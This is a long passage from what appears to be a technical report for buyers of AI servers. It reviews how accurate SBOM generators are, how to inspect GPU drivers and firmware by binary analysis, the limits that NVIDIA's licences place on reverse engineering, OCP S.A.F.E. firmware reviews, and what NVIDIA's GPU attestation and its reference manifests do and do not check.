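The lockfile mattered most. When the researchers removed it, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs and gave no warning, and cdxgen's recall on Rust fell to 3.2%. A customer would probably notice an empty list, but a list with 3% of the components could be mistaken for the complete inventory of a small program.

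*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) reports a more favourable result. The output of Syft and Trivy fully matched the ground truth when the tools had lockfiles. However, the ground truth also came from the lockfiles, so the result shows that the tools can copy a lockfile faithfully. A library that someone pasted into the source folder would be missing from both the SBOM and the ground truth, and would not lower the score. The recall figures for JavaScript and Rust have the same limitation.

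Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran a harder test on 100 Python projects. To establish the ground truth, they read the package files, including those with non-standard names that tools tend to overlook, and traced the import statements in the code. Two of the researchers checked every entry, and the resulting list contained 660 packages.

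GitHub's gh-sbom did best, with 73.84% precision and 58.50% recall, but it produced valid SBOMs for only 36 of the 100 projects. cdxgen had 29.78% precision and 42.96% recall, and Syft had 17.69% and 12.39%. ScanCode found none of the packages. The precision figures may be too low, because some tools list indirect dependencies that the ground truth sometimes omitted.

In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) identified the dependencies of 600 projects, 200 in each of three languages, using each language's own package tools. The table gives precision first and recall second.

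| Generator | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 33.7% / 57.3% | 46.8% / 38.2% | 88.2% / 86.7% |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 44.4% / 66.4% | 79.3% / 98.4% | 87.9% / 80.3% |
| Trivy | 20.3% / 32.3% | 55.7% / 54.9% | 65.1% / 26.5% |
| Syft | 13.2% / 34.1% | 55.7% / 36.9% | 63.8% / 40.0% |

The Microsoft tool's recall on Python is 66.4% in this table but 24.38% in the test by Wang and colleagues. The projects, the ground truth and probably the tool's version differed. A tool therefore has no single accuracy figure, and a buyer can tell little about how complete an SBOM is from its "tool name" field.

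### Two tools, two lists

Besides the smaller Python test, Wang and colleagues ran six generators on 3,287 projects in C/C++, Java and Python, first using the generators' October 2024 versions and then their October 2025 versions. From the resulting 55,444 SBOMs, they measured how far the tools agree by dividing the number of packages that two lists share by the length of the longer list.

| Language | Average agreement, 2024 | Average agreement, 2025 |
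|---|---|---|
| C/C++ | 7.84% | 6.77% |
| Java | 12.77% | 8.70% |
| Python | 10.09% | 8.42% |

These figures show that many of the lists are incomplete, unless the tools were meant to cover different things. They don't show that over 90% of the entries are wrong. If one tool lists 100 packages and another lists ten of the same 100, agreement is 10% even though every entry may be correct. The SBOM formats allow such differences because they define how to describe a component more precisely than which components to include.

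Different versions of the same tool also produced different lists. On C/C++ projects, the average agreement between a tool's 2024 and 2025 lists was 51.62%. A driver maker that updates its generator could therefore send customers a very different list for nearly unchanged software. A buyer who compares the SBOMs of two driver releases should first check whether the tool version changed.

Two tools may identify the same component differently. Prado and colleagues describe a JavaScript package that cdxgen identified by a commit hash, Syft by a web address and Trivy by its version number, 0.1.3, although all three had read the same lockfile. A vulnerability search by version number could find the package in Trivy's list and miss it in the others.

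SBOMs can lack required fields, and one missing field can cause other components to be left out. Bhuiyan and colleagues collected GitHub's SBOMs for 10,000 projects in ten languages. None met the US minimum elements of 2021, because none named a supplier for any component. Versions were listed more often, but coverage varied by language. Every direct dependency had a version in 98.8% of Swift projects, 83.3% of C projects and 29.9% of Python projects. If a direct dependency had no version, GitHub also left out everything beneath it in the dependency tree.

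### Files that no package record covers

All these generators start mainly from package records. Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Software Dark Matter*, started from the files instead and asked which of them no package record accounts for. They studied the Debian- and Ubuntu-based images among the 5,000 most-downloaded containers on Docker Hub, a public library of container images. Their tool worked through each image as follows:

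1. It unpacked the image layer by layer.
2. It discarded logs, caches and temporary files.
3. It looked up the remaining files in an index of Debian and Ubuntu packages.
4. It treated files in the standard folders of language package managers as accounted for.
5. It counted what was left as untracked.

On average, 30% of the files in an image were untracked (the median was 21%), and every image had at least one untracked file. These figures exclude each image's first layer, because its files usually come from whoever made the base image.

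Most untracked files pose little danger, and CISA allows an SBOM to leave out files that are not code. Reddypalle and colleagues therefore kept only files that the container's start-up program can reach or that looked like keys or passwords, which left about 1% of files. In an image for Jenkins, a widely used program for automating software builds, the remaining files included private keys that were identical in every copy of the container. Someone with the image could use those keys to impersonate another user's build machine.

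The same study found 57 Jenkins plugins that bundled a different version of a library than their package files declared. Customers would find this error hard to spot because the SBOM lists the library with a plausible version number. The listed version may have no known flaws even though the version that runs does.

The causes of these gaps included engineers copying files into an image by hand, scripts downloading software without a package manager, and repackaging that removed the record of where the code came from. The study was not about NVIDIA's AI containers, but they could have the same gaps wherever NVIDIA's engineers copy compiled libraries into an image without installing them as packages.

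### How far this carries over to firmware

Most of this evidence comes from languages whose package managers keep records that SBOM generators can read. GPU drivers and firmware are written largely in C and C++, where such records are often missing. None of the studies measured SBOM accuracy for GPU drivers or firmware, so applying their figures to these components is an inference.

The evidence on C is thinner. Reichmann and colleagues used small programs written for their tests. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on C/C++ projects but had no ground truth. Bhuiyan and colleagues checked only whether the fields for C and C++ components were filled in, not whether the values were right.

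Yu and colleagues came closest to directly measuring accuracy on firmware when they tested lists made after the build. They took 1,173 compiled files from 718 Debian projects, choosing components that were missing from the reference lists of two existing binary tools. Those two tools and two others each identified at most three of the 1,173 components. RelicBOM, their own tool, uses a language model to read the text left in a file, then checks the model's suggestions against the file. It identified 464 components, or 39.6%, and 78.7% of its entries were correct.

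This test was hard by design. Existing tools can do well on libraries in their reference lists. Many of those lists are likely to include a popular library such as Mbed TLS, but probably not a component that a GPU maker wrote for its own use. Some of the information was also missing from the files. The project's name didn't appear in any readable text in 198 of them, and fewer than half of the files with a known version contained that version.

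Yu and colleagues then ran RelicBOM on 101 proprietary firmware images from network security appliances and cars. It reported 193 products, including 148 that neither of the two other scanners they tried had reported. In the image from a car's infotainment system, for instance, a file named like a graphics library contained text identifying the QNX operating system and its release. Nobody outside the makers knew what the images contained, so the researchers could not calculate recall. They also had no supplier SBOMs to compare with their results.

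A web search found no study that compares a firmware maker's own SBOM with the verified contents of its firmware. The accuracy of the SBOMs that buyers of AI servers would receive is therefore unmeasured.

A maker's list may well be better than these results suggest, because the maker has the source code and its lawyers need to know which outside code it contains. NVIDIA's licence notices name Mbed TLS in the GSP firmware, so the company has a record of it, though a generator that reads only package files might have missed it. If NVIDIA built its SBOM from both licence records and tool output, the list could be far more complete than either source alone. If it only ran a generator on the source folder, the tests on copied C code suggest that the list would have serious gaps. A buyer should ask which method the maker used.

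### CISA's expectation of accuracy

CISA is more optimistic. The 2021 minimum elements asked recipients to tolerate mistakes because few organisations had much experience with SBOMs. The 2026 edition replaces that rule with one about accepting updates and corrections. CISA says this is because technology has improved the data enough that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate".

That explanation cites no measurements, but some evidence supports it. With a lockfile, cdxgen found over 98% of JavaScript and Rust packages, and the Microsoft tool reached 98.4% recall on Java. Syft and Trivy have also improved on JavaScript. According to Prado and colleagues, slightly older versions produced empty SBOMs from the standard JavaScript lockfile, and the newer ones produce partial lists.

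In the follow-up by Wang and colleagues, however, agreement between tools did not improve between 2024 and 2025. This doesn't directly contradict CISA, which was comparing 2026 with 2021, but CISA's expectation seems reasonable only for software with a lockfile, a suitable generator and little copied code. Nobody has shown that it holds for statically linked firmware.

The passage may be more useful as a standard of conduct than as a description of current SBOMs. CISA asks SBOM authors to correct errors promptly, and says that organisations may consider errors, including those caused by a poor choice of tool, in their risk decisions. A supplier whose SBOM omits Mbed TLS therefore cannot excuse the gap by saying that its generator does not detect copied code.

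### A valid signature on a wrong list

A digital signature makes it possible to detect any change to an SBOM after signing, including a correction. If the firmware team in the earlier example signs its list, the signature is valid even though the list omits Mbed TLS. The signature check would fail if a customer added the missing entry.

CISA says under "Validation" that an SBOM's accuracy, coverage and completeness depend on how its author made it. These qualities need different measures from a signature and are "out of the scope of the SBOM Minimum Elements". An SBOM can therefore have all 17 fields filled in and a valid signature but still omit components that CISA's coverage rule requires, and the minimum elements include no test for such omissions.

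When an author discovers an error in an SBOM, CISA wants a revised SBOM with a new version and timestamp, but the signature on the old file stays valid. A buyer who keeps the old file with the purchase records could go on verifying it successfully for years after the maker has corrected the SBOM. The buyer therefore needs to ask for updated SBOMs even when the firmware has not changed.

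## How can a buyer inspect a driver or firmware image?

A buyer who doubts an SBOM can make a second list from the software itself and compare the two. For closed software this means binary analysis. The procedure is much the same for a driver, a BMC image or boot firmware:

1. Obtain the exact release that the SBOM describes, and record its version and hash. AMD (2026), for example, issued release notes in May for release 25.06.10 of the firmware for its MI300X GPU. An SBOM for a neighbouring release could differ for perfectly good reasons.
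2. Check the supplier's signature on the file. If the check fails, stop, because any list made from the file may describe something the supplier never shipped.
3. Unpack the file. A firmware image often holds a compressed file system in a format such as SquashFS or JFFS2, which needs its own tool.
4. Identify the components in each unpacked file from its readable text, its symbols (the names of functions and variables) and its code.
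5. Write down each component with its version, the evidence for it, and whether its code is inside the file or in a separate library that the file loads.
6. Compare the result with the supplier's SBOM and ask the supplier to explain the differences.

*UniBOM* (2025) tests much of this routine on 258 firmware images for wireless gateways from D-Link, OpenWrt and TRENDnet. The researchers unpacked every image with Binwalk, an open-source extraction tool, and ran ordinary SBOM generators on the contents. They then used Grype to check the resulting lists for known vulnerabilities.

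Firmware usually lacks package records, so the analyst also has to search the file system for signs of each component, according to *Automated SBOM-Driven Vulnerability Triage for IoT Firmware* (2026).

### Text, symbols and matching functions

The easiest clues are text that programmers wrote for other people, such as version banners, copyright notices and error messages. Yu and colleagues cite a file called libplmsys.so.1.9, whose name indicates neither its project nor its release. The file contains the text "Plastimatch 1.9.4", which gives both.

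Symbols and library names are more exact but easy to misread. Most Linux programs use the ELF file format, which lists the shared libraries a program needs. A program might require libgsl.so.27 and GLIBC_2.35. The 27 is the version of the libgsl interface, and 2.35 is a version of the C library's interface. An inspector who recorded either number in an SBOM as the installed release could check for the wrong vulnerabilities.

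If the text is gone, the inspector can compare the code with that of known libraries. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DERED*, sort the instructions in each function into seven kinds, such as arithmetic, data movement and comparison. They then count how often each kind follows each other kind. If c(i,j) is the number of times that kind j follows kind i, the corresponding entry in a seven-by-seven table is:

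p(i,j) = c(i,j) ÷ the sum of c(i,t) over all seven kinds t

A table can record how often one type of instruction follows another in a function. If ten instructions follow an arithmetic instruction and four of them move data, the entry for "arithmetic, then data movement" is 0.4. The table serves as the function's fingerprint, and it changes less than the raw instructions do when a developer compiles the same source for another processor. A neural network compares two fingerprints, and a similarity score above 0.65 counts as a match.

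A match shows that two programs share code, but not where the code came from. The compression programs minizip and lzbench both contain code from the library bzip2. A tool with lzbench in its database could find the shared code in minizip and wrongly report that minizip contains lzbench. The inspector would then accuse the supplier of omitting lzbench and search for flaws in a program that isn't there. To avoid this error, Chang and colleagues look at how central the shared code is in each program's map of function calls and how that code connects to the functions the program offers to others.

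### An example with two lists

Yu and colleagues analysed wcsinfo, a small program from the astronomy software Astrometry.net. In the table below, the inspection results are theirs and the supplier's list is fictional.

| Component | Supplier's list | Inspection | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| QFITS | Not listed | Version 6.2.0, with code inside the file | The supplier missed a copied library |
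| Astrometry.net | 0.94 | 0.93, in separate text from the name | The list describes another release, or the inspector chose the wrong number |
| GSL | 2.7.1 | The program loads libgsl.so.27 | No conflict; the release has to come from the library's own file |
| anqfits | Not listed | Named in the text, with no evidence of its code | Too little evidence to call this an omission |
| cfitsio | 4.2.0 | Nothing in the text names it | The inspection missed it, or the supplier's list covers more than this program |

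The most important finding is that QFITS was omitted. Astrometry.net includes a copy of it in its own source folder, so this is the same kind of omission as the copied Mbed TLS.

For the version conflict, the inspector should first compare the file's hash with the one in the SBOM. If the hashes differ, the two lists describe different files. If they match, one of the version numbers is wrong, and it may be the inspector's. In tests by Yu and colleagues, their tool gave the right version for 89.3% of the components it had identified when one text string contained both the name and version number. When the number appeared elsewhere in the file, as it does in wcsinfo, the figure was 57.1%.

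The cfitsio row is the hardest to settle. The supplier's list may cover the whole Astrometry.net suite, or the build may have removed the library's text from this program. Function matching could help decide between these explanations. Asking a language model might not, because the model used by Yu and colleagues also suggested cfitsio, a related astronomy library, without any text to support it. Their tool's later checks rejected the suggestion. An inspector who skipped those checks would have cfitsio on both lists without evidence that the program contains it.

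### What encryption, stripping and static linking hide

Encryption hides the most from an inspector, who can compute the encrypted image's hash and perhaps check its signature but cannot list its contents without the key. The supplier has to provide either a readable copy or evidence from someone who has seen one.

Stripping removes symbols that a program doesn't need in order to run, including the names of internal functions. The list of shared libraries and most of the readable text remain. A statically linked library isn't on that list, so the text and code are the only clues to it.

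Developers may remove the text too. In LibPNG, an image library, more than 95% of the text is printed messages, and *LibDB* (2022) notes that developers can remove most of them with a build setting. They can also strip out functions that the program never calls. Ubuntu programs use on average only 5% of the functions in the standard C library, so a trimmed program may contain only a small fragment of a library for a tool to match.

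Versions are harder to recover than names. Yu and colleagues cite a count in which only 42.5% of 1,405 open-source library versions contained a version number in their text. In another count, of the 50 compiled libraries that developers most often bundle into Python packages, 24% had a version that a simple text search could find, 66% stored it in a form that such a search misses, and 10% had none. An honest inspector will therefore enter "unknown" for many versions.

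### How accurate is binary analysis?

Published results vary widely, partly because some tests use only libraries that the tool already knows. Chang and colleagues report an F1 score of 97.7% for detecting libraries. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In a test on 40 Linux programs, *BinCoFer* (2025) reports that its own tool found 64.9% of the libraries (recall) and that 89.3% of the tool's reports were correct (precision). A rival tool, LibAM, found 93.6% of the libraries in the same test, but more than 60% of its reports were wrong. A buyer could use a tool like LibAM to draw up questions for the supplier, but its output is too unreliable to send as a list of errors.

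Tools do worse in larger tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested eleven tools on 1,873 libraries in 2026 and found average recall below 60%, according to Yu and colleagues. The open-source tools had every test library in their databases, so missing database entries can't explain all the missed libraries.

Searching for a component's vulnerabilities usually requires its correct name and release. In the test on components missing from other tools' databases, RelicBOM, the tool by Yu and colleagues, identified both correctly for 186 (17%) of the 1,066 files whose release the researchers knew.

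These tests used ordinary Linux programs. Recall is unknown for the proprietary firmware images, but two security researchers checked the 148 products that only RelicBOM had reported and found evidence in the files for all of them.

Binary analysis is therefore much better at showing that a component is present than that it is absent. A buyer who finds clear evidence of a library that the SBOM omits has good reason to challenge the supplier. An inspection that finds no omissions is only weak evidence that the SBOM is complete.

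### What AI has changed

Language models have made it easy to read the text in thousands of compiled files, though their suggestions still need checking. When Yu and colleagues switched off the main rules that RelicBOM uses to check these suggestions, recall rose from 39.6% to 54.7%, but the output grew from about one entry per file to more than six. Most of the extra entries were libraries that the program merely loads.

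At October 2026 prices, RelicBOM cost less than half a US cent per file. Yu and colleagues estimate that analyzing an image with 1,000 program files would take about 2.3 hours and cost $4.70. The model they used, gpt-oss-20b, has published weights, so a buyer with confidential firmware can run the model on their own hardware. The analysis took about a minute per file on a single local GPU.

*AI-Enabled High-Confidence Firmware Bill of Materials Extraction* (Wright, 2026) presents FABLE, which the software company GrammaTech developed with US Navy funding. FABLE combines hashes, code matching, emulation (running the firmware on a simulated device) and AI to identify the firmware's components, and gives each component a confidence score based on how far the methods agree. The abstract gives no accuracy or cost figures.

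I expect checking the results to be the main expense now. In the tests of RelicBOM, one researcher had to judge 381 entries by hand because the file alone did not show whether it contained a component or only mentioned it. Yu and colleagues do not say what the same inspection would have cost without AI, so the saving is hard to quantify. Their prices also cover only identifying components, not working out what the code does. Still, at under $5 for a large image, a buyer can afford to run the tool on every firmware release.

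### Applying the procedure to a GPU driver

Inspecting NVIDIA's Linux driver takes at least three approaches. For the open kernel modules, the buyer can read the published source, list its components, and compile and install the modules from it. The list then describes installed code that the buyer built itself.

The libraries that programs load, such as libcuda, come compiled. A buyer can start by checking which other shared libraries these files request and any version strings they contain. NVIDIA's acknowledgements narrow the search for components.

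The GSP firmware is the hardest part to inspect. The files are easy to hash, but their contents may not have the structure of an ordinary Linux program. Yu and colleagues expect that their method would have to rely on text alone for firmware that is a single image without lists of shared libraries. The same difficulty could affect a VBIOS.

An inspector can test the method on Mbed TLS, which NVIDIA has acknowledged is in the GSP firmware. Finding the library and its version would fill a gap in NVIDIA's notice. If the inspector cannot find it, the method has missed a component known to be there, so its failure to detect other libraries is little evidence that they are absent.

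### BMC and boot firmware

BMC images are often easier to inspect because many contain a small Linux system. Unpacking one may produce hundreds of separate files, along with BusyBox, a single program that supplies many standard Unix commands. If the maker started from OpenBMC, the inspector can get a list of components to look for from OpenBMC's public source code. The maker's own additions will still need binary analysis.

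Some GPUs have their own management controller. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) describes three vulnerabilities in the controller on AMD's MI300X, one of which could crash services such as OpenBMC. An inspector should therefore expect to find OpenBMC in the firmware for that GPU and ask about any SBOM that omits it.

Boot firmware usually consists of many small modules, commonly in a variant of the Windows program format. RelicBOM reads only ELF files, so it would need a new component to handle these modules. With 3mdeb's Dasharo firmware, the inspector can compare the SBOM with coreboot's public source, but not with the source of AMD's closed-source files.

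### What NVIDIA's licences allow

A buyer should read the licence before starting, because some of these techniques breach it. Under NVIDIA's driver licence, dated February 2025, customers may not "reverse engineer, decompile, or disassemble the SOFTWARE provided in binary form". They also may not bypass encryption or translate firmware into another "architecture or language", which could well include turning it back into readable source code.

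The licence does not define reverse engineering. Disassembling the GSP firmware to match its functions is clearly forbidden. Computing a hash or checking a signature seems safe, since neither involves recovering how the software works. Searching a file for readable text is less certain, and a buyer should get legal advice before doing it systematically. The ban does not cover the parts that NVIDIA supplies as source code, and customers may modify those parts.

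The enterprise licence that NVIDIA (2026) issued in May places a similar ban on AI Enterprise and the company's networking software. It also forbids customers from reverse engineering output from NVIDIA's proprietary development kits, such as the CUDA Toolkit. Read literally, this would prohibit a buyer from disassembling a CUDA program that its own engineers had compiled.

NVIDIA's licence for a high-performance computing kit bars the customer from reverse engineering the software and lets NVIDIA audit the customer's use of it (NVIDIA, 2025).

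Local law may allow more inspection than the licence does. The *General NVIDIA License Terms* (2024), which the German cloud provider STACKIT posted for its customers, makes an exception to the ban "to the extent applicable laws specifically require". The matching clause in NVIDIA's driver licence has no such wording. A buyer who wants clear permission needs it in a contract signed by both sides, because under the driver licence, different terms in a purchase order are void.

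### Review by someone with the source code

A reviewer who receives the source code from the maker avoids the licence problem and most of the guesswork. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that develops open designs for data centre hardware, runs S.A.F.E., a programme for such reviews that Microsoft and Google helped to launch in 2023. Before then, each cloud company commissioned its own audits, and other customers never saw the results (Bryankel, 2023, *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*).

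Under the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), the maker chooses a reviewer from an approved list and agrees on what to examine. The reviewer studies the design and the source code, the maker fixes what it can, and the reviewer checks the fixes before writing the final reports. The framework has three scopes, each building on the one before.

| Scope | What the reviewer examines | Examples |
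|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source code and architecture | Ways around secure boot, hard-coded passwords, leftover debug access, outdated libraries with known CVEs |
| 2 | Boundaries between parts of the device | Protected execution environments, attestation, encrypted links |
| 3 | Resistance to physical attack | Faults induced in a chip, secrets leaked through side channels such as power use |

*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes findings that no component list would reveal. In one device, their team at the security firm NCC Group found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new protected environment, which could allow one to exploit the other. In another device, the team induced faults in the main chip and quickly showed that an attack on its secure boot was plausible.

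A review can cover different parts of a device at different scopes. A processor's root of trust might get a scope 3 review and its main cores only scope 2, so a buyer should ask which parts the reviewer examined and at what scope.

### The short-form report

The reviewer gives the maker a detailed report, which usually stays confidential, and writes a short-form report for publication. The short form is a signed, machine-readable file that identifies the firmware by its hash and lists each vulnerability with a severity score and a brief summary. A buyer can use the hash to check whether a review covers its firmware. OCP keeps the published reports in a public GitHub repository, sorted by vendor, year and product.

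If a vulnerability will take a long time to fix, the maker may withhold it from the published report, typically for up to 90 days, or delay the whole report. Withholding findings seems to conflict with Bryankel's description of the short reports as "unredacted". According to the reviewer IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, the maker can share withheld findings with its cloud customers under a confidentiality agreement. A large buyer should ask for the same access.

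The maker also decides whether to publish the report. If no report is public, the maker may never have commissioned a review, or it may have chosen to keep the report private. Kondziela and colleagues add that a reviewer can refuse to issue the short report if the maker supplied too little information.

The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* says that a device becomes an "approved product" and gets a logo once the reviewer submits the report, even though the review has no pass or fail result. A buyer who sees the logo knows that a review took place, but has to read the report to learn what the reviewer found.

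OCP tries to protect the quality of the reviews. New reviewers start with a year's probation, and no reviewer may audit a company that controls it. OCP can suspend a reviewer for mistakes such as endorsing firmware with hard-coded credentials. The maker still picks the reviewer, so a buyer might reasonably give more weight to a review from a firm that has published detailed findings before.

### AMD's MI300X and other reviewed firmware

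AMD was one of the first companies to try publishing a short-form report for a data centre GPU. In October 2023, Bryankel wrote that AMD had prototyped one for the MI300X line. A web search did not find the report, so a buyer would have to ask AMD for its scope, findings and firmware hash. A report from 2023 could not cover release 25.06.10. OCP requires a review of every production version of the firmware, although for a later release the reviewer can focus on the changes.

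In May 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed serious vulnerabilities in its graphics and data centre processors, found through audits and outside reports. AMD's summary does not identify the audits as S.A.F.E. reviews. One flaw could let a virtual machine reach the image-decoding hardware assigned to another and possibly read or change that machine's data. This was a failure to isolate parts of AMD's own hardware, so even a perfect list of third-party libraries would not have exposed it.

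AMI reports that its Aptio Community Edition boot firmware and MegaRAC Community Edition BMC firmware completed S.A.F.E. audits in 2024. Server makers often modify AMI's code, and a modified image has a different hash, so the buyer of a finished server also needs a report for the server maker's image.

Some projects disclose more than the short-form report. NCC Group also published its full report on Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data centre chips. A buyer of a closed GPU could ask to read the full report on that GPU under a confidentiality agreement.

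### Requirements added in 2026

S.A.F.E. sets out how to conduct a review but not which security features a device must have. OCP added rules for those features in January 2026 with S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices). Its *Requirements* (Hummel, 2026) asks makers to have an approved laboratory review their design and source code under S.A.F.E. and to publish the short-form report.

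Makers must also deliver an SBOM with every production software release, including firmware. *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article promoting the testing company Keysight's review service, places the software rules in a baseline for all product types. The SBOM rule should therefore apply to GPUs, servers and network cards.

Other rules would make the SBOM more useful. Makers must update third-party components for every production build, even if the current version has no known flaw. They must also disclose where their cryptographic code came from. For a library such as Mbed TLS, that would include saying it is open source.

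S.O.L.I.D. still has no fixed pass mark. Hummel writes that a product need not be free of vulnerabilities and that customers should decide case by case whether the remaining ones are acceptable. According to Semiconductor Engineering, if a device does not meet a requirement, the reviewer documents whether it is secure despite the gap.

The SBOM rule also does not specify a format, a set of fields or a test of completeness, so a maker could apparently satisfy it with a list that omits Mbed TLS. The S.A.F.E. reviewer could catch such an omission, because they have the source code and already look for outdated libraries. A buyer can ask the maker to have the reviewer compare the SBOM with the source code as part of the review, and to state in the published scope document that the reviewer did so.

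## How can a buyer tell that a machine runs the listed software?

The quickest check is for an administrator to compare the versions the machine reports with those in the SBOM. For example, NVIDIA's command-line tool nvidia-smi prints the versions of a GPU's driver and VBIOS. This check finds honest mistakes, such as a server that missed an update, but it is weak against tampering because whoever alters the software can make it report any version.

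Attestation is harder to fool because the GPU signs the report itself. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces how this works on NVIDIA's H100. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns into each GPU a unique identity key that software on the host cannot read. The GPU then combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign reports. A measurement is a hash or other value that a device records about its firmware or settings.

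The GPU's secure boot rejects firmware that lacks a valid NVIDIA signature. But NVIDIA has signed many releases, so a buyer who has the SBOM for one of them still needs to know which release is running.

### Attestation step by step

The party that checks the report is called the verifier. It can be a program on the same machine or a remote service. For an H100, the exchange goes roughly like this:

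1. The verifier picks a random 32-byte number, called a nonce. Because the number is new each time, an attacker cannot replay a report from a day when the machine was clean.
2. The verifier gives the nonce to the NVIDIA driver, which asks the GPU for its measurements over SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard protocol for this purpose.
3. The GPU returns 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. It signs the report with its attestation key.
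4. The verifier checks five certificates that link this key to NVIDIA. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. The verifier swaps the last one, the root certificate, for its own copy, in case a compromised driver supplied a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of them.
5. The verifier checks the signature on the report and confirms that the report contains the nonce from step 1.
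6. The verifier downloads two reference manifests, one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS version, and checks their signatures. A reference manifest (RIM) is a maker's signed list of the measurements that a genuine, unaltered device should report.
7. The verifier compares the GPU's measurements with the values in the manifests. A single mismatch makes the overall result a failure.

Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes two ways for a customer to run these checks on a rented H100. The local verifier runs inside the customer's virtual machine and shows the result there. NVIDIA's remote service returns a signed token that the customer can show to other people. The token is better evidence for anyone outside the machine, since a compromised machine could print "passed". A customer who wants to rely on the result should also choose the nonce.

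According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, these tools check reports from GPUs in confidential computing mode. This mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU and blocks the host from most of the GPU's controls. A buyer who plans to run GPUs in the ordinary mode should ask what attestation, if any, will be available.

NVIDIA makes the GPU, issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and runs the remote verifier. Intel sells an alternative verifier, Trust Authority, but Intel says it gets the manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA even when customers run it locally. The security firm Census Labs tested attestation on early-access Google Cloud machines with H100s. The main steps worked as expected, but the testers could not independently verify the firmware at the base of the process, and they concluded that the signing arrangements concentrate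 trust in the vendors. Researchers have also shown that attackers with physical access to a machine can extract attestation keys, which would let them sign false reports.

### What the manifests cover

NVIDIA generates the GPU manifests when it builds the driver and the VBIOS. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its manifest service lists six kinds of thing that a GPU measures:

- fixed hardware configuration
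- firmware and VBIOS
- the state of the hardware after start-up
- settings that can change while the GPU runs
- driver microcode, meaning code that the driver loads onto the GPU
- signed data in a proprietary format

Anyone can look up which manifests exist, so a buyer can check before signing a contract whether the exact releases in a supplier's SBOMs have them. A wiki page of the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, describes the service as it stood in April 2025. One request returned a list of identifiers for GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, network-card firmware and the switches that connect GPUs to each other. For example, NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 identifies a driver release for the H100's chip.

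Some genuine releases may not have a manifest. In the forum thread *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a prospective buyer of NVIDIA's H200 noticed that the service had no manifest for one of the GPU's VBIOS versions, though it had one for what seemed to be a newer version. NVIDIA advises users not to use a version if the lookup keeps failing. Without a manifest, the buyer couldn't confirm by attestation that a GPU was running that VBIOS, even if the SBOM for it were perfect.

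The GPU manifests contain very little information about what each value means. In the example manifest for driver 590.16 in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*, each entry has an index number, a 48-byte hash and a generic name such as "Measurement_0", but no entry identifies a file or component.

NVIDIA documents its network devices much better. For each index, it publishes a description and says whether the manifest includes a reference value. The table below summarises this for three network devices and the switch trays in rack-scale systems.

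| Device | Main contents of the manifest | Left out of the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-7 network card | Boot code and the code that runs afterwards | Security settings fixed in the chip's hardware |
| ConnectX-8 network card | Firmware, its configuration, general hardware configuration, debug status | Hardware configuration specific to one card, the oldest firmware it will accept, details of its debug token |
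| BlueField-3 DPU | Firmware of the security controller, the network part and the Arm processor cores | Rollback counters and security configuration |
| Switch tray | Firmware of the BMC, the boot firmware, a programmable chip and the switches | Serial numbers, build dates, unused entries |

A buyer can use the ConnectX-8 manifest to detect debug access. According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements*, the expected debug status has every bit clear. If someone has used a debug token on the card since its last reset, the card's measurement will not match the manifest.

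The omissions for the BlueField-3 are harder to accept. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* lists 11 measurements, six of which have no reference value. Two of the six are for rollback counters, which stop a device from going back to old firmware with known flaws, and four are for security configuration. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* says that the manifests include only measurements "that affect the security of the device". This suggests that the excluded measurements do not affect security, but a security configuration surely does.

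NVIDIA labels these six measurements "instance-based", so the right values probably differ from card to card, which is likely why the manifest has no reference values for them. A buyer who relies on the manifest still has nothing to check them against. For the switch trays, NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* tells verifiers to ignore any measurement without a reference value. A verifier that treated a BlueField-3 the same way would pass a card with the right firmware and the wrong security settings.

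A buyer can partly fill this gap by recording the omitted values when the hardware arrives and checking later for changes. Because these values are hashes, a difference would not show which setting had changed, and the first recording would prove nothing about the card's state on delivery.

Some switch-tray components keep two copies of their firmware in separate flash chips, and the tray's manifest lists the same expected measurement for both. A tray with an altered spare copy should therefore fail the check, even if the other copy is sound. It could also fail briefly during an ordinary update, while the two copies differ.

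### The modified driver that passed

A GPU can pass attestation that uses a "driver manifest" even when the machine has loaded a modified kernel driver. A developer studying NVIDIA's H100-generation GPUs discovered this after compiling and loading a modified kernel module for another experiment. The developer had expected the manifest to hold hashes of the kernel modules, and a buyer might also assume from the name that attestation checks the kernel driver.

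In February 2025, a developer posted the question *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* on NVIDIA's forum. According to the reply, the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly".

Other NVIDIA documents are consistent with this reply. NVIDIA's list of measured items includes "driver microcode" but no kernel module. Its *GPU Claims*, which defines every field in an attestation result, has fields for the driver's version and the driver manifest's signature but none for a hash of the module the host has loaded. A modified module can keep the original version number, so a matching version doesn't show that the module is unmodified.

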